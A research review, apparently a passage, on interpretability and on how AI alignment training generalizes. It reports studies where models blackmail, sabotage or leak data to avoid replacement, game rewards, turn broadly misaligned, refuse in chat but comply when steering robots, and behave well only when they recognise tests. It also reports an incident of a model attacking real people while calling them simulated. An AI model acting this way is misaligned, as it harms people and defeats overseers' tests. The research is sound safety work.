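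Huang and colleagues found that some states in early layers strongly affected the output but were poor predictors of whether it would be correct. They think the network computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. For instance, a network that gets the price range wrong may still have represented the price correctly. The most useful variable to check is therefore one that the answer depends on and that the network sometimes computes incorrectly.

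Each method also needs considerable prior knowledge. For the hierarchical heads, researchers had to think of both rules and work out what trace one of them would leave in the attention patterns. Li and colleagues also needed many comparable networks to find out how reliable that sign was. Counterfactual simulation needs only one network and no examples of wrong answers, but it requires a verified mechanism, its location in the network and correctly answered prompts. Researchers couldn't have used it to discover that a bracket network was counting unless they had already considered that possibility.

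"Unseen" is also a weaker condition in the second study. Li and colleagues controlled the training data and could exclude a whole class of strings. Llama 3's training text isn't available, so Huang and colleagues instead tested prompts that differed from those they had used to locate the mechanism. The training text certainly included Chinese names and prices in other currencies. Their results show that a check developed on one set of prompts carries over to another, but not how well it would work on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

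### A failure predicted from a counting mechanism

Knowing a mechanism can also suggest a specific input that will break it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. A language model receives chunks of text without their lengths, so it has to estimate the current line's length in characters, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so "aluminum" has to go on the next line.

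Gurnee and colleagues found where the model represents the character count, and confirmed that the count matters by replacing it with another, which changed where the model broke the line. Some of the attention heads involved attend to the previous line break, where the count begins. On a wider range of text, those heads sometimes attended to the characters "@@" instead. Diffs, which list the changes to a file, use "@@" as a separator, and it can make sense to start counting from there.

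This suggested that "@@" would disturb the count in ordinary prose. Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the example about aluminum without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. As a control, they tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most made a new line somewhat less probable, but it usually remained the model's top prediction. The few pairs that reduced its probability sharply are mostly used in code or as separators, and the size of the reduction correlated with how much a pair drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break.

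Here the causal account led to the discovery of an odd failure that nobody would have thought to test for. But the clue came from watching the heads process computer code. Studying them only on ordinary prose would have given a correct account of how the model counts characters in prose, without revealing that "@@" could disrupt the counting. The heads' role changed with the input, as did that of the sign-matching heads in the bracket networks.

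### Reading mechanisms in large models

Line breaking is close to a best case for working out a mechanism. The task is common in training text, even very small models can do it, and Gurnee and colleagues could generate as many test examples with known character counts as they wanted. They still list several open questions, including how the model combines the widths of earlier lines, how it handles uncertainty in its count, and what it does when several next words of different lengths are plausible.

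Both kinds of prediction are harder in larger models. Li and colleagues expect single attention heads to matter less in them, and outside artificial tasks nobody has a list of the rules a model might have learned. Huang and colleagues repeated the country task on a model with 13 billion weights. On unchanged prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 and the best confidence score was 0.649. They did not run the task on a 70-billion-weight model because of the computing it would have required.

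Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that common methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social perception in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives. Predicting behavior on new inputs is a demanding test of this kind, because an explanation can fit the inputs it was derived from without predicting behavior on others.

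Companies that build large models have scaled back their efforts to explain them completely. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less about how they reach an answer. Google DeepMind's team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

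Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons in modern language models are much easier to understand than most researchers believe. Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, treats each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

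If the estimate is roughly right, finding the parts of a mechanism may take much less work, but predicting what they do together on unfamiliar inputs would still be a separate step. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to this line of work, points out that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate problems before they appear in use. A neuron's label describes the text on which someone observed it. In the language models that add with a bag of heuristics, individual neurons have clear functions, but knowing those functions wasn't enough to predict which sums the models would get wrong.

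## What alignment training on examples and on principles carries over to new situations

After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further to behave as they intend, for instance to answer honestly and refuse harmful requests. Much of this alignment training consists of examples of approved responses. Like the 15 sums modulo 5, these examples fit more than one rule. A model that declines to use blackmail in a thousand office scenarios may have learned not to blackmail anyone, or only how to respond to office scenarios of that kind. Nobody has traced the computation behind most of this behavior, so almost all the evidence about which rule a model learned comes from testing it in situations unlike its training.

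### Refusing the bait, with and without reasons

Anthropic tests its models with fictional scenarios that give them an opportunity and an incentive to misbehave. In one, a model working as an email agent receives information that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models from several companies blackmailed the employee.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged its misconduct over three kinds of tests that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

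| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals of similar bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals of similar bait, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first dataset had about 10,000 transcripts of an AI agent in situations much like the tests, and the agent declined the bait in every one. For the second, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, then deleted the instructions before training. The agent still declined every bait, so the datasets differ mainly in how often it discusses its values instead of just ignoring the opportunity. A transcript in which the agent ignores the bait also fits the rule "get on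 with the assigned task", and the discussion of values may have helped by ruling out such interpretations.

In the advice dataset, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asks what to do, and the model gives a careful answer. The model never faces the temptation itself, so these examples are much less like the tests than the bait data is, but they worked as well as a bait dataset 28 times as large.

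Giving advice was not enough on its own, though. In the last step of producing the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. This is plausible, but rewriting can improve an answer in many ways at once, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better reasons from that of better answers in general.

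They also ran a broader automated assessment that covers many other kinds of misconduct. The bait datasets, including the large one, did not improve its results, while the advice dataset gave the best overall score of the models compared. So two models with about 1% misconduct on the bait tests had learned different things, and the bait tests could not show it. Something similar happened in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on bait scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. (The two models differ in other ways too.)

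Some of Sonnet 4's good conduct depended on incidental features. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its original safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to such chats, misconduct on the bait tests fell faster during training, even though the tools were irrelevant to the user's requests.

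### The same examples, two different values

If training examples fit more than one rule, a developer could try to teach the model the intended rule first. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this by training a model on many synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, the developer's description of how the model should behave. This step comes after pretraining and before the model is trained on any examples of that behavior.

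The clearest demonstration by Li and colleagues uses examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences would suit someone who values affordable things, someone who values American things, or someone who just likes cream cheese. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by attachment to America. They then trained both copies on the same cheese examples.

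The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese examples covered none of these subjects. The documents alone had a weaker effect, so the models weren't just repeating what they had read. The examples seem to have led the models to act on the values the documents described.

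Li and colleagues then tested the method on misconduct. In their tests, a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The training examples were short conversations without tools. Training on both documents and examples cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. Deliberative alignment, an established method that trains on examples with written reasoning about the spec, left misconduct at 48% and 14%, respectively.

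The setting of these tests was new, since the agent worked through long tasks and came across the opportunity unprompted. But the tests are about self-preservation, which Li and colleagues had written the spec to address, down to passages on Buddhist ideas of impermanence. The result shows a principle carrying over from discussion to action, but not to moral problems the documents never raised.

The advantage also shrank when Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many examples with written reasoning to reach the same result, not counting the documents themselves. At 80,000 examples, training on the examples alone worked about as well, and both versions showed almost no misconduct. Either the documents only reduce the number of examples needed to learn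 the same conduct, or the test had become too easy to reveal a difference. Each point in this comparison comes from a single training run.

### Explaining rules or adding more of them

Developers disagree about what a spec should contain. OpenAI's leans more toward explicit rules, and Anthropic's toward values and judgment. Supporters of values argue that someone who knows why a rule exists can work out what it requires in a case nobody foresaw. Those who prefer rules object that values are vague, and that a model can use them to justify almost anything.

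Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third instead added subrules until it was as long as the second. The amount of training data was the same for all three. Adding either reasons or subrules lowered misconduct compared with the rules alone.

They differed more in a failure that Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm.

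| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This supports giving reasons, at least for rules that a model has a motive to bend. It's less clear that reasons would work better in cases nobody foresaw, because all the tests involved a threat to the agent or its goals, which a few good subrules could cover.

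### Principles that a model states without acting on them

A model could also learn a spec as a fact to recite, the way it learns that Paris is the capital of France. Kutasov and colleagues worried about this when they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of such documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the constitution doesn't mention the blackmail scenarios. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had absorbed more than its wording. But the models, and even Claude Opus 4.5, still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think".

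A model's stated belief can fail to have the expected effect on its later learning. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, such as by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this in training can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, but telling them during training that the hack is acceptable in this case usually prevents that. To test whether a belief learned in advance would have the same effect, Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws.

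The model took up the belief by every measure they tried. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks. Then it learned to hack and became broadly misaligned anyway. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment in four training runs was between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, the chance that the four highest scores would all belong to the four runs with documents is

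$$\frac{4!\;5!}{9!} = \frac{1}{126} \approx 0.008$$

so the documents probably made things worse. When Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical stances, the models that learned to hack did adopt those stances. Their explanation is that documents can create a new association but have trouble overriding one that the model already has, such as the one between cheating and being a bad character. That would fit the cheese experiment, where the model presumably had no strong prior view of what cream cheese stands for.

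OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a larger negative result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents describing AIs that make the right choice, and another copy on as many documents in which the AIs make the wrong one. It then trained both on reasoning and coding. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the two models differed in the expected direction. On a varied set of chat tests they mostly scored about the same, though on one test the model trained on wrong choices behaved better. On tests that required actions, the average scores of the two models and of a third trained without any such documents were indistinguishable.

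One possible reason is that OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so no examples of good conduct followed the documents. Li and colleagues also got much weaker results from documents alone. But documents can work without matching examples. Kutasov and colleagues followed theirs with only a small amount of general chat data, which was not meant to teach any particular conduct, and the model still misbehaved much less than one trained on the chat data alone. Their documents described Claude's own character, while OpenAI's were about AIs in general. However, fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also helped in Anthropic's experiments. Anthropic's improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI's later training was on reasoning and coding.

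### Harmful lessons that spread

A model can learn a bad general rule from its training examples. Jose and Stastny recount that in 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, and it began giving harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 6,000 examples of insecure code are enough to make an aligned model praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect largely disappears when the same code is presented as material for a security course. As in the cheese example, what the model learned from identical examples depended on the reason it could infer for them.

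A narrow lesson, "write insecure code", fits the training data too, so why don't models stop there? One possibility is that a change toward harmful conduct in general lowers the training loss with smaller changes to the weights than a change confined to code, much as a rule can need smaller weights than a table. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* shows that the broad change can be very small. It produced the effect by adding to a model's weights only the product of two lists of numbers,

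$$\Delta W = b\,a^{\top}$$

For a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, that means adjusting 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The resulting models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, so damage to their language ability can't explain the harmful answers. The effect also appeared in three families of models, some with as few as half a billion weights.

A small broad change only partly supports the argument, since a narrow change might be just as small. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* looked for a narrow solution by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. None of the 29 schedules it tried produced a model that fitted the harmful examples at least as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. This suggests that narrow solutions are hard to reach with ordinary training. But the search covered one model and one subject, and it varied only step sizes,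 one of many things a developer could change.

The persona study, one of the few in this area to examine a model's internal state, offers a more specific reason. It found a small set of directions in that state, present before any harmful training, that harmful examples from four unrelated subjects all drew on. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no harmful training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. If the model can already represent a harmful character, learning to play it may be easier than learning a new habit that applies only to code. However, removing the same directions from the weight updates had no effect (misalignment was 26.6%), so training can evidently activate the persona through other changes to the weights.

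With the amount of bad data fixed, spreading it over more subjects increased broad misalignment. Varied data favors general solutions elsewhere too, as with the Markov chains, whether or not those solutions are desirable.

Training data that looks harmless can also cause misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless answers that the models took to be false, in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The more firmly a model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became, and for mathematics the share of misaligned responses rose from 4% to over 60%. After training, the model stated the wrong answers but still assigned higher probabilities to the right ones on multiple-choice questions. It may have learned a general habit of saying things it knew to be false, rather than just the wrong answers in its training data. In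 *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found that training a model to stop refusing requests in one narrow subject can also cause wider misalignment.

The same tendency to generalize can help developers. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare into an ordinary training run at OpenAI. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own responses and training reinforces the ones that score well. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, their model did better than one given the same amount of training without the added data.

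They also trained a model on good conduct in health conversations alone, and it improved on tests unrelated to health. Earlier OpenAI work had found that training on bad health advice caused broad misalignment. The model trained on these traits was harder to push into harmful behavior with prompts, and further training on bad medical advice did less harm to its behavior outside medicine. For that last result, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so some of the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general.

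### Refusals that depend on wording or setting

Other trained behavior doesn't carry over to enough new situations. Safety classifiers, which screen other models' responses, are a simple case. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that several of them had learned to treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is harmless, because the two almost always occur together in common training data. In one dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labeled "unharmful". Classifiers trained on data with more varied safe responses relied much less on the wording.

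Models can also refuse unsafe tasks less often when they control a robot than when they answer in text. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when asked in text for instructions, but only 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the type of control. On a real robot with one type of control, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its trials on the real robot.

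Much of this happened because models often failed to recognize an object from the camera images. To separate that from a failure to apply a principle, Sun and colleagues told the models what the objects were. On three of the tasks, models then refused in 172 of 210 samples when they only had to describe a plan for the robot, but never when they had to carry it out. In the 174 runs where a model went ahead with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cite these dangers in text. They had the relevant fact but didn't retrieve it when they needed it, a little like the networks that stored a fact where the second step of a chain couldn't use it.

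In a task that involved stabbing a doll, with the objects named, GPT-5.6 Sol refused in every text sample but attempted the stab in every simulated trial. Its refusal evidently depended on the setting as well as on the act. This inconsistency is more informative than the compliance, which isn't alarming in itself because stabbing a doll hurts nobody. Each task had few trials and only one wording.

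### Tests that models recognize

Sun and colleagues note that models that suspect a test would probably refuse more often, so refusals in ordinary use could be rarer than they measured. This is a problem for every result above, because the rules "behave well" and "behave well when tested" lead to the same behavior in every test that a model recognizes. No number of such tests can show which rule a model learned, just as no number of sums up to 4 can show whether a network learned addition modulo 5 or addition capped at 4.

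Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $m$ when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does, and suspects one in a share $r$ of cases. Its measured misconduct is

$$(1-r)\,m$$

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, misbehaves 50% of the time otherwise ($m$), and recognizes 96% of tests ($r$). Testers would measure a misconduct rate of 2% and would have a 13% chance of seeing no misconduct in 100 tests. If the model suspected a test in 10% of its real work, it would misbehave in 45% of that work.

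The value of $m$ is invented, but the 96% comes from a pre-release test described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 96% of episodes, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider that possibility without believing it or acting differently because of it. Anthropic's own audits, which cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, provide a closer measure. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, an investigator with access to the model's internal state found signs of test awareness that a judge linked to a concrete choice the model made. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model's conduct better or worse, or by how much.

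There is some evidence that alignment training can look more effective than it is because models recognize when they are being tested. A research digest, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*, summarizes work in which deliberative alignment greatly reduced scheming, but part of the improvement came from models recognizing the test. OpenAI raises the possibility that training on documents about AI conduct could also make models better at spotting a test instead of better behaved. The same concern applies to model spec midtraining, in which a model reads at length about AIs facing replacement and is then given a scenario about an AI facing replacement.

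The risk is smaller for *Teaching Claude Why* in one respect. The experimental models finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so their pretraining text couldn't have included them. The scenarios could still have seemed contrived to the models, and Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. The advice data's better results on the broader assessment suggest that the model learned more than how to refuse a familiar temptation. But that assessment is also a test, and Anthropic designed both it and the training. Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't rule out harmful conduct in scenarios their tests don't cover, and that they can't fully explain why the methods work.

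A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during a security evaluation by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the evaluation through software they used. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its claim that the targets were simulated was therefore at least sometimes more an excuse than a belief. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model says it thinks nothing is real.

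Good behavior is harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test.

Evaluators could try to make tests more realistic, but models keep getting better at noticing tests. Evaluators could also change a model's internal states during a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, asks developers to give outside evaluators access to these states, partly for this purpose. If evaluators can suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and its behavior stays the same, "behave well when tested" becomes a less likely explanation for that behavior.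 How much less likely depends on whether they have found the part of the internal state that the model uses to recognize a test, and on what else the suppression changes.
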